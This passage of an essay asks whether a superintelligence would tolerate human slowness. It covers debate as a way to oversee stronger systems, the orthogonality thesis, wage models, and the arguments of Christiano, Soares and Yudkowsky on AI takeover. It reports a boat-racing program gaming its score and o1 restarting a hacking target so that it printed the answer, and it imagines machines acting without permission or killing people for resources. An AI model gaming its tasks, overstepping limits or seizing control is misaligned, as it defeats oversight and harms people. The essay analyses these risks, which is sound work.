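This is encouraging for people facing a mind much stronger than their own, but Shamir's result assumes a prover that can do any calculation the questions require. For the hardest claims, no physical machine could do those calculations. The result also applies only to exactly stated claims.

### Two machines and a judge

Most questions people would ask a superintelligence don't come in that form. In "AI Safety via Debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that would work in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person judges which made the better case. The judge doesn't have to find the flaws in an argument, because the opposing system has an incentive to point them out.

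A dispute over arithmetic shows how this could help a weak judge. Two machines have added up a column of 1,024 numbers and report different totals. The judge doesn't have time to add the numbers herself, so she asks each machine for the totals of the top and bottom halves. Because their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. She picks a half they disagree about and repeats the process with it. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which she checks in the column. As long as one machine is honest, she can catch a wrong total from the other.

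In experiments, debate has helped most when the debaters could see something the judge couldn't. In "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story. The debaters could quote from the story, but the judges had to choose between two answers without reading it. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges chose correctly 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

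These debaters' advantage was that they could read the story, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges who have all the information but can't understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in "On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs" (2024). Debate again helped weak judges when a text was hidden from them. On tasks such as mathematics, where judges and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed, and judges sometimes did as well by answering the question themselves. Judges did reliably better with debate than when a single model argued for an answer that might be wrong.

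Whether people can rely on such reasoning also depends on how far the machine's ability exceeds theirs. In "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models supervise stronger ones in several games. They estimated that if the stronger system were 400 Elo points ahead (about ten wins for every loss), supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only about 10% of the time in a game where the supervisor had to find a weakness deliberately hidden in a program. These are extrapolations from games, but they suggest that a superintelligence could easily be too far ahead for people to supervise it reliably.

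Debate can also fail when both machines are much cleverer than the judge. In the arithmetic example, the honest machine can always identify which half contains the mistake. In a long argument about economics, it might be able to tell that the conclusion is false without being able to find the wrong step among a thousand plausible ones. A dishonest machine could build such arguments deliberately. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round this in "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" (2025). They proved that an honest machine can win without doing much more work than its opponent, but only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in the steps. Many real arguments may not meet that condition.

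### Plans and values

Suppose a city asks a very fast machine to redesign its bus network. The council requires daytime waits of no more than 15 minutes and a cost within budget. The machine produces a plan with a formal proof that it meets both conditions, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Then the council finds that the plan has no buses after midnight, so nurses who finish late at the city's hospital can no longer get home.

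The proof was correct, but the council had left something out of the statement. The Riemann hypothesis could be stated in a few lines of Lean, and people had spent more than a century making sure they agreed on the question. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good bus service, let alone a good life. If the council tried to list everything it cared about, the list might become too long to check, and a machine searching for any plan that satisfied the list would probably find one that exploited whatever was missing. A similar problem arose when the only test of a translated proof was whether Lean accepted it, because a system could pass by changing the argument.

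A formal proof also doesn't establish that its assumptions about the world are true. Lean could verify that passengers would wait less than 15 minutes if traffic moved at a certain speed, but someone has to measure the traffic. For some parts of a plan, a proof is enough. Programmers can prove that the software for a set of traffic lights never shows green in both directions, and people can rely on that without following the proof.

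A debate could help the nurses more, because an opposing machine could mention them even though the council hadn't. But residents may disagree about whether the late buses are worth higher fares. A judge could keep dividing that dispute into smaller questions, as with the column of numbers, and still not reach one she could settle by looking up the answer.

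## Would greater intelligence make a system tolerant of human limits?

Suppose the city council spends three weeks discussing the machine's bus plan, misreads one of its cost tables, and then votes to keep a slow route through the old town because residents are fond of it. A tolerant machine would wait patiently for the vote. It would make allowance for the council's error, perhaps by pointing it out and letting the council vote again. It would also let people decide for themselves, by running the slow route even though it had found a better one.

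A mind can have some of these qualities without the others. A chess engine will wait indefinitely for a move but makes no allowance for a blunder. A father may happily spend ten minutes watching his daughter put her shoes on the wrong feet but not let her decide whether to go to nursery. Letting people make their own decisions is usually hardest, because it means accepting an outcome that looks worse.

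### Can a machine be impatient?

People dislike waiting because they get bored, have other things to do and won't live forever. None of these reasons has to apply to a machine. Its operators can pause it while a person thinks, so the person's answer would seem immediate to the machine. Or it could work on many other problems in the meantime.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warns against assuming that machines would have human drives. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that show giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently thought of the women as attractive in themselves and didn't ask whether an insect would find them attractive. Assuming that human slowness would irritate every fast mind may be the same mistake.

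A machine might still acquire impatience from people. Bostrom points out that a mind copied from a human brain could inherit that person's motives, so an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed might find conversation with ordinary people almost unbearable. Language models learn from human writing, and *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Goli and Singh that found them less patient than people when choosing between earlier and later rewards. But a model that chooses $50 today over $60 next month when asked doesn't necessarily mind waiting for a person's next message.

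Delay can also be a problem for a machine that never gets bored. If its goal is to stop a city's water pipes from leaking, water is lost every week that the city council spends discussing repairs, even if the machine is paused in the meantime. The machine would have a reason to hurry the council, or to start digging without permission, even if it felt nothing. How long it would wait would depend on its goal and how much a delay would interfere with it.

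### Does understanding people mean excusing them?

According to a French proverb, to understand everything is to forgive everything. A superintelligence would presumably know that people can hold only a few items in working memory, act on about ten bits of information a second, and often invent reasons for their choices without realising it. It might then see no more point in blaming someone for a slow or biased answer than in blaming a short person for not reaching a high shelf.

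This is quite a good argument that the machine wouldn't resent people, but it doesn't show that the machine would let them decide anything. An engineer who understands why a bridge is weak isn't angry with it, but she still closes it to lorries. The philosopher P. F. Strawson described a similar change in how people treat each other in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). When we decide that someone can't help what he does, we stop resenting him, but we also tend to see him as someone to manage or treat rather than argue with. A machine that excused every human mistake might, for the same reason, stop trusting people with important decisions.

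Understanding a weakness also makes it easier to exploit. Kellin Pelrine beat a superhuman Go program because he understood one of its blind spots, and a con artist needs to know which stories frightened people will believe.

Experiments give some idea of how clever people treat someone they know is less able. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. High-ability players cooperated less when they learned that their partner had low ability. They may have expected such a partner to make cooperation fail, so this isn't necessarily evidence of ill will.

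Evidence from the centipede game is also mixed. Two players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share of a pot of money, or to pass and let the pot grow. One study found that strong chess players exploited the mistakes of weaker ones. A later study found no connection between stopping early, as game theory recommends, and skill at the backward reasoning behind that recommendation. None of these experiments shows that clever people become gentler when they notice a weakness.

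### Does better reasoning lead to better morals?

A superintelligence would also be able to think about right and wrong, perhaps better than people can. Myers and Everett suggest in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that many people implicitly assume a more intelligent machine would be more moral.

The historical evidence for this assumption is mixed. In a summary of his paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But the German Nobel laureates in physics Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark supported them enthusiastically, and eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Many of the scientists who opposed the Nazis were also Jewish, or had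 Jewish colleagues and relatives, so their opposition may not have come from their intelligence.

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020) makes a better argument, based on how minds learn. A mind has to respond to relevant evidence and ignore the rest to understand the world, and it has to respond to other things that matter, such as someone's pain, to behave well. Railton suggests that these abilities may develop together, and he points out that psychopaths have problems with some kinds of thinking as well as with morality. If he is right, a machine that learned to be brilliant would normally become responsive to people's interests too, and removing that responsiveness might damage the rest of its intelligence. Such a machine would notice when a person felt rushed and take that into account.

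Railton's argument is the strongest defence of the idea that intelligence brings morality, partly because he claims only that the two would normally go together, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known reply to arguments of this kind. It holds that a mind could, in principle, combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, meaning one it wants for its own sake. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A very intelligent machine might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

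Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says only that these combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that they are equally likely or that programmers could easily give a machine the goal they chose. The thesis allows for a superintelligence that is devoted to people as well as one that ignores them, so we can't infer tolerance from intelligence alone.

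Dung defends the thesis by distinguishing knowing what is right from caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world while wanting only to make paperclips. It could reconsider its goal but would have no reason to change it, because it would probably make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them.

People sometimes revise their deepest goals after thinking about them. Dung replies that nobody reasons their way out of wanting food or oxygen, and that a machine's final goal might be more like those drives.

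Even in people, moral conclusions can have little effect on behaviour. In a 2014 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked American professors about eating meat. Of those who specialised in ethics, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, and the difference from the other professors was too small to be statistically reliable.

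Dung's distinction works less well against Railton, who thinks that learning would make a machine respond to people's interests, not merely give correct answers about them. To rule this out, one would have to show that a machine can become generally intelligent while pursuing almost any goal. Dung has some evidence from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that it earns a higher score. Researchers can train programs to pursue all sorts of scores, including foolish ones. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and the boat circled, hitting the same targets for points without finishing the race.

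But a boat-racing program contains no information about people. Dung accepts that nobody yet knows whether training with almost any scoring rule could produce a system that handles a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If not, a system's abilities would put some limits on its goals.

### If there are moral facts

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. In 2018, the mathematician Olle Häggström showed how this view could lead to the conclusion that a superintelligence must be moral. Suppose they are right and a sufficiently intelligent mind can discover moral truths. Suppose also that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, a view philosophers call internalism. A superintelligence would then discover what it ought to do and be motivated to do it.

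Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in this area of philosophy accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists hold a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or fully rational, and a machine might be neither.

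Dung argues that even the strong version gives people no protection. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, perhaps because it used the word "wrong" without fully understanding it, but the machine would kill people whether or not the internalist was right.

A realist can reply that a machine like this lacks some important knowledge, so it isn't superior to people in every domain. Some philosophers would add that certain goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday, even if he planned everything else perfectly. If a goal can be irrational, a more rational mind might give it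 up.

Bostrom can accept all of this, because his thesis is about skill in planning, not rationality in this broader sense. A machine that was irrational in Parfit's sense could still outwit everyone. The realist may be right that such a machine wouldn't deserve to be called a superintelligence, but people would still have to worry about it. The realist needs something like Railton's argument to show that nobody is likely to build one.

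A moral superintelligence might still be intolerant of human limits. If it discovered that raising pigs for meat was a terrible wrong, it might close every pig farm immediately, without waiting decades for people to accept the idea. A moral realist could say that respecting people's choices is itself a moral requirement, but philosophers disagree about how much weight it should have when those choices harm others.

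### The farmer and the slower minds around him

People already live with many minds that are slower or simpler than their own. A farmer might have a small daughter, a father with dementia, a sister with an intellectual disability, a dog, several hundred pigs and an ants' nest under his yard. His intelligence is the same in every case, so it can't explain why he treats them so differently.

A father is patient with his two-year-old daughter mainly because she is his child. Such care doesn't require much intelligence, since orangutan mothers nurse their young for up to eight years. Reasoning helps a little, because he knows that she isn't being spiteful when she drops the eggs. Laws also protect children, particularly those whose parents are poor or cruel. Young children worked in British coal mines until 1842, when Parliament banned women, girls and boys under ten from working underground,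 and there is no reason to think adults had just become more intelligent.

A farmer's father asks five times in an hour whether the cows are in. The farmer loves him, remembers what he used to be like, and knows that he may end up the same way himself. Understanding also helps, because it is easier to answer a question for the fifth time if you know that the other person can't remember the first four answers. But a fraudster could use the same knowledge to convince the old man that he had agreed to sell a field. A superintelligence would not expect to grow old as people do, so it would lack one of the farmer's reasons for kindness.

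His sister manages her own money and sometimes spends it badly. If they live in England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids anyone to treat her as unable to make a decision merely because it is unwise. This is unusually close to leaving someone free to choose even when that freedom has a downside. It took a law to establish this, after long campaigns by disabled people and their families.

Educated people have often argued against tolerating the limits they saw in others. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had classed as "feeble-minded". American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws in the twentieth century, with the support of many scientists. Researchers later found that Buck had done well at school. The officials had badly misjudged her abilities, and they used that judgement to justify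 deciding for her whether she could have children.

A farmer lets his dog sleep in the kitchen but sends his pigs to the slaughterhouse. Differences in intelligence don't easily explain this, since pigs do about as well as dogs on some tests of learning. The farmer is fond of the dog and makes his living from the pigs. He forgives the dog for chewing his boots, but even the dog has very little freedom, since he decides where it lives and whether it has puppies.

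People who understand farm animals well can reduce the animals' suffering and still kill them. Temple Grandin, an American animal scientist, worked out what frightens cattle and designed curved walkways that keep them calm on the way to slaughter. The cattle suffer less, and the slaughterhouse runs more smoothly.

Moral arguments have also persuaded some people to stop eating meat, and have helped bring about laws such as the European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens, which took full effect in 2012. But these arguments mostly work on people who already care about suffering and hadn't thought much about farm animals.

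A farmer building a barn pours concrete over an ants' nest. He has nothing against ants, but it doesn't occur to him to do anything else. The physicist Stephen Hawking used a similar example to explain why a superintelligence could be dangerous without being malicious. Entomologists understand ants much better than the farmer does and often admire them, but still kill large numbers for their collections.

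None of these cases closely resembles people's relationship with a superintelligence. Ants can't object to the barn, and dogs didn't design their owners. Whether a machine would have anything like the farmer's affection for his daughter depends on how people build and train it. His reliance on the pigs raises the separate question of what a powerful system might gain from people. His intelligence explains very little of his kindness, so the analogies give no good reason to expect kindness from a more intelligent mind.

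### What the tapper can't stop hearing

A machine that wanted to be patient and forgiving would also have to judge correctly what people find difficult. The tapping experiment described earlier suggests that this gets harder the more one knows, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Newton (1990) reports in the abstract of her dissertation that listeners named 2 songs out of 150, rather than the 3 out of 120 given in popular accounts such as Defense Industry Daily's. Both figures are below 3%.

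Newton also asked people who knew which tune it was but had neither tapped nor listened. Like the tappers, they expected about half the listeners to name it, which suggests that simply knowing the answer makes a problem look easier. But *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026) describes an experiment in which speakers read out ambiguous sentences and overestimated how often listeners would understand what they meant. People who knew the intended meaning and only overheard the speakers did not overestimate it. Perhaps trying to communicate something also makes it seem clearer.

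People can overestimate how well they are understood even when they know their listeners don't speak the language. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, native Mandarin speakers made this mistake when speaking Chinese to Americans, although they had been told that the Americans knew no Chinese. The Americans also thought they had understood much more than they had.

People make similar mistakes about machines. Petrasch and Jucks showed 327 students videos of conversations with a chatbot. In one, a student asks the chatbot when the cafeteria closes, arrives to find it already shut, and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." A flat computer voice reads out her reply, and the chatbot has no way of knowing that she found the cafeteria shut. The participants still tended to expect it to recognise her sarcasm and apologise.

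*Lifting the curse of knowing* reports that feedback improves people's ability to take another person's perspective. Petrasch and Jucks also mention a study of sarcasm in emails, in which writers stopped overestimating how well readers would understand their messages after reading them aloud in the opposite tone to the one they intended.

A superintelligence would know far more than any tapper, so it would have more opportunities to make this mistake. It could first test its explanations on a model of each listener, but that model would be only as accurate as the superintelligence's ideas about how people think.

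### Do AI models expect people to be too rational?

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested what today's language models assume about human thinking by asking them to predict which of two options a person would choose. One choice might be between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone who wanted the highest average payout would take it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

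The researchers used 9,831 such problems, each of which at least 15 people had already answered. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers measured how closely the models' predictions matched the choices with the highest average payout, and how closely they matched the choices people had made. The table gives the results as correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

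| Model | Match with the highest average payout | Match with people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the highest average payout, so every model predicted that people would be more rational than they were. The more capable models generally predicted people's choices better than the weakest one did, but they also overestimated people's rationality more. When GPT-4o answered without writing out its reasoning, the correlation between its predictions and the highest payout fell to 0.28, but its predictions were also less accurate. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

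In a second experiment, the models had to work out what someone liked from their choices. A child who takes one red sweet instead of a bag containing a blue and a green one probably likes red more than if she had taken it instead of a single blue one. The models compared 47 such choices to decide which were the best evidence of a preference. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier study.

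People in that study also reasoned as if the person choosing was almost perfectly rational, so the models may have picked up a mistake that people make about each other. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the gambles, so they can't say whether people would have predicted them better than the models did.

A machine that assumed people were rational would find it hard to allow for human error, because it would often mistake an error for a preference. If a woman chose the worse gamble because she had misread the odds, the machine would conclude that she liked taking risks. It might then offer her more risks to respect what it took to be her wishes.

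### Guess two-thirds of the average

Later experiments have used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so 33 would be a good choice. If everyone reasoned this way and picked 33, 22 would be better. Perfectly rational players who expected the same of each other would pick 0. People usually stop after one or two steps of this reasoning.

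Alekseenko and colleagues had five language models play against groups described to them, such as economics students or people at a game theory conference. Four of the five usually chose lower numbers than people had in earlier experiments, and the researchers concluded that the models tend to overestimate how sophisticated their opponents are. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, usually chose higher numbers than people had.

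HSE University, where most of the researchers work, announced the results under the title *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, and added that models often lose by playing "too smart". But a good player should choose a number below the average, because the winning number is only a fraction of it. Multiplying the average human number by that fraction gives a rough idea of the best choice:

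| Opponents and target | Average human number | Best choice | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Undergraduates, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Game theory conference audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

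All three models overestimated the game theorists. They overestimated students in some cases and underestimated them in others, and GPT-4o chose too high a number in two of the three games. The instructions told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so when playing students it may have been trying to act like a student as well as to beat one. These results are therefore much weaker evidence that models overestimate people than the gambling study is.

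The published version of the study also tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. By contrast, Lu's *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that models playing the same kind of game reasoned at most about one step ahead, less than people had in experiments.

A model's own choices may also be a poor guide to what it expects of people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave many models tests that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but the advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

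A more capable machine could probably correct its mistakes about people if it had a reason to. Liu and colleagues mention a language model that other researchers trained on the same collection of gambles, which predicted human choices about as well as models designed for the purpose. A superintelligence could learn from a much larger record of human mistakes. It could then use that knowledge to explain a mortgage so that a tired borrower would understand it, or to work out which bad mortgage he would sign.

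## What reasons would a powerful system have to leave room for slower people?

A superintelligence that could predict when a tired borrower would sign a bad mortgage would still need a reason not to offer it. That reason could be kindness, but it could also be self-interest. A superintelligence might put up with people because they were useful, just as a shopkeeper may wait patiently while a customer counts out coins because he wants the sale.

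### Hiring ants

Grace (2023) thinks it is misleading to argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She argues that ants would be well worth hiring. By her estimate, a colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, worth perhaps $3, and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 a day. Ants could also clear pipes from the inside or carry glue to a crack behind a wall. People don't hire them because they can't explain the job to ants or promise to pay them, but a superintelligence could explain a job to people.

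Grace adds that the two sides wouldn't need to share many concepts. If people could tell ants that leaving the house would save the ants' lives, both sides would gain. But people would make this bargain only as long as it was less trouble than killing the ants. She also concedes that humans, unlike ants, may eventually have no skill that the stronger side lacks. Being able to communicate doesn't guarantee good terms either. A shepherd can tell his dog what to do, and the dog gets food and shelter but no say in whether to work.

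### The doctor and the engineer

People could still have paid work even if machines were better at every job. The economics writer Noah Smith explains why in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, using the theory of comparative advantage. On this theory, the best person for a job is whoever gives up the least valuable alternative to do it, even if someone else could do it better.

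Smith supposes that a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour by seeing a patient, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 by seeing the patient. The table shows what one machine with that much computing power and one doctor produce in total in an hour, if the doctor's next-best job is worth $50 an hour. It uses Smith's figure for engineering first and then a lower one.

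| Value of the machine's engineering | Machine does engineering, doctor sees patient | Machine sees patient, doctor does other work |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,200 | $1,050 |
| $500 | $700 | $1,050 |

When an hour of the machine's engineering is worth $2,000, the doctor keeps her patients, even though the machine is five times better at treating them. But computing power might become so plentiful that machines had already done the most valuable engineering, and another hour of it was worth only $500. The machine should then see the patient, and the doctor would have to take the $50 job. She would still have a comparative advantage in something, as everyone always does, but she would earn much less from it.

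Smith thinks the value of the machines' best work could keep rising, because a richer society would want more from them. He claims only that well-paid human jobs are possible, and that they require something that limits machines without limiting people. A shortage of chips would do this, since people don't need chips to think, but a shortage of land or energy would limit people too.

Wages could even fall below the cost of food. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), the researcher Matthew Barnett shows this with a standard model of an economy, in which

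output = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

Here *L* is the amount of labour, *K* is the amount of capital, such as buildings and railways, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* are each less than 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds:

wage = *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ

If *a* is 0.6 and AI workers increase the supply of labour 100-fold while nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. AI workers would also build more capital, but they couldn't make more land. If capital also grew 100-fold and *b* were 0.3, the wage would still fall by 37% unless better technology made up the difference.

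Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for a while, perhaps many years, and then to approach physical limits. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and labour becomes scarce. AI workers would remove this floor, since they could keep working for a wage that covered only their running costs. Barnett guesses, independently of the model, that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

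People could live on rent, shares or public payments instead of wages, but only if someone enforced their claims. The theory of comparative advantage assumes this enforcement, because it compares trading with being left alone. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, trade benefits people who already have some protection from the machine, but it doesn't provide that protection. Countries often do better by trading with their neighbours than by conquering them, because much of a country's wealth lies in its people's skills and in buildings that war would destroy. This reason may not apply to a superintelligence, which might want only the land and energy.

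The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull a cart as well as ever, but their owners had more profitable uses for the land and human effort the horses required. Smith expects governments to prevent anything similar from happening to people, for example by limiting how much land and energy data centres can use. This seems a sensible policy while people control their governments, but it gives a machine no reason to obey the limits if no government can restrain it.

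### Earth's share of the sunlight

A superintelligence might leave people alone because they need so little of what is available. The sun shines in every direction, and the fraction of its light that reaches Earth is

*r*² / 4*d*² = (6,400 km)² / (4 × (150 million km)²) ≈ 0.00000000045

where *r* is Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the sun. A machine that surrounded the sun with solar panels could therefore leave a gap for Earth and lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its power.

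In 2024 Yudkowsky answered this argument by applying the same fraction to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault had about $170 billion, so his equivalent of Earth's sunlight would be about $77. He would never miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger for that reason alone. He might easily spend it on something he wanted, so whether he parts with it depends far more on what he wants than on how rich he is.

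Yudkowsky adds that if a machine did want people to survive, a smaller sun would be enough. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food takes far more.

Some readers objected that Arnault gives to charity, and that people would only be asking to keep what they already have. A billionaire who had taken over someone's small business would probably agree to pay its founder a pension of $77 a year, but out of sympathy or because refusing would look bad. The argument from the size of the sun was supposed to work on a machine without those motives.

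It is less clear that a superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that developers train AI systems on harder and harder problems, which rewards systems that don't give up. He mentions a hacking test in which the computer that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way to start a new copy of the computer with a command that made it output the answer. This is a good example of persistence, but persisting at an assigned task is quite different from wanting unlimited resources.

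### A trillionth of a machine's resources

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists several reasons why an indifferent superintelligence would kill people in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Earth would freeze if the machine used all the sun's energy. Living things also contain energy it could use. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to get rid of people than to watch them closely enough to prevent this.

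Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, replied that the machine would gain almost nothing by killing people. He guesses that doing so would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on protecting animals they will never see or honouring gods they don't believe in. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would therefore matter more than the resources at stake.

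Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He is more worried about wars between AI systems than about indifference to humans. A month's delay would hardly matter to a machine with the whole future ahead of it, unless a rival could use that month to destroy it.

A trained system might have at least a slight preference for people's survival. Christiano points out that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on helping weaker creatures, though evolution wasn't directed at making them kind. Developers, by contrast, reward language models for treating people well, and the models learn from the writing of people who are often kind. Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that they would end up a million times less kind than humans.

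Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to exchange favours with people they knew. Christiano replies that if ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, there are probably many ways for a mind to become kind. A single species is weak evidence about machines, but human kindness makes it hard to be nearly certain that machines would have none.

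A better objection from Soares is that caring about people slightly might not do them much good. He and Yudkowsky develop it in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A machine with a small preference for helping people would also have many other preferences, which would affect how it helped. Many people who love nature would still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and a machine that was fond of people might likewise remove things about them that it disliked. It might hold everyone to the moral standards of the 2020s forever, or grant every wish, including a wish for the end of the world. It might also count worms as people and build a paradise mainly for them.

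Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound much harder than it is. If people tried to help a weaker species that could talk, and it hated the help, most people would stop and try something else. Soares worries more about help that its recipients keep accepting. A machine might offer people a long series of improvements that they liked at the time, but that together turned them into something they would have rejected at the start. By the end of the exchange, Soares was somewhat more willing to believe that a machine with the wrong goals would keep people alive and change them.

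A powerful system could avoid harmful help by giving less of it. Leaving people alone seems a simpler goal than making their lives go well, and is closer to what tolerance requires. But a system using most of the solar system's resources could hardly avoid affecting people, so it would still need to know which effects they would mind.

A machine with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty, or enjoy having power over others. Christiano accepts that this is possible, because he argues only that machines would probably not be indifferent to people.

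He also suggests a selfish reason for sparing people. A machine that had apparently defeated humanity might be in a simulation, run by people who wanted to see how it would treat them. Suppose it thought there was a one in a million chance of this, and that it would gain 1% more resources by passing the test. The expected gain would be a hundred-millionth of its resources, so sparing people would be worthwhile if it used only a billionth of them. But the machine could do the same calculation for a test that rewarded cruelty, so it would need some reason to think that a test rewarding mercy was more likely.

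### Mothers and newcomers

Developers might be able to build kindness into a powerful system instead of relying on it to appear by accident. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts. "If it’s not going to parent me, it’s going to replace me," he said, according to Fortune (2025). Another Fortune article reports that he doesn't think people could stay in charge by force, because he expects a superintelligence to want to survive and gain more control. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

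Hinton has continued to promote the idea, most recently in a Canadian radio interview in February 2026 (TechCentral.ie, 2026). He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. Entrepreneur reports that he admits he doesn't know how to build such a machine. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same 2025 conference, disagreed with the whole approach and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and ability to make their own decisions.

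Li's criticism is good. Mothers are extremely patient and tolerate almost any mistake, but they leave a baby very little room to make its own decisions. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and who looks after it. Good mothers give up this control as their children grow up, but people might never grow up by a superintelligence's standards. People would also be unable to fire the machine, which would be a serious problem if it were wrong about what was good for them.

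Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning anything that can feel, than one that cares only about humans. He thinks the AI would itself be sentient, and that people feel for animals partly because the brain uses the same circuits to understand others as to understand itself.

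Nobody knows whether an AI would be sentient, but Patel raised the problem that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs. If there were 8 billion people and 8 trillion AIs, and a superintelligence cared about each of them equally, people's interests would make up about a thousandth of the total. That is a billion times more than Christiano's trillionth, and probably enough to live on. But whenever people's slowness got in the AIs' way, the superintelligence would weigh the interests of a thousand AIs against those of each person.

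Developers have also written down how they want their current models to behave, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes close to asking for tolerance. It asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and not to undermine human oversight. It also compares Claude to a newcomer who should be careful not to break or override things it has inherited and may not understand.

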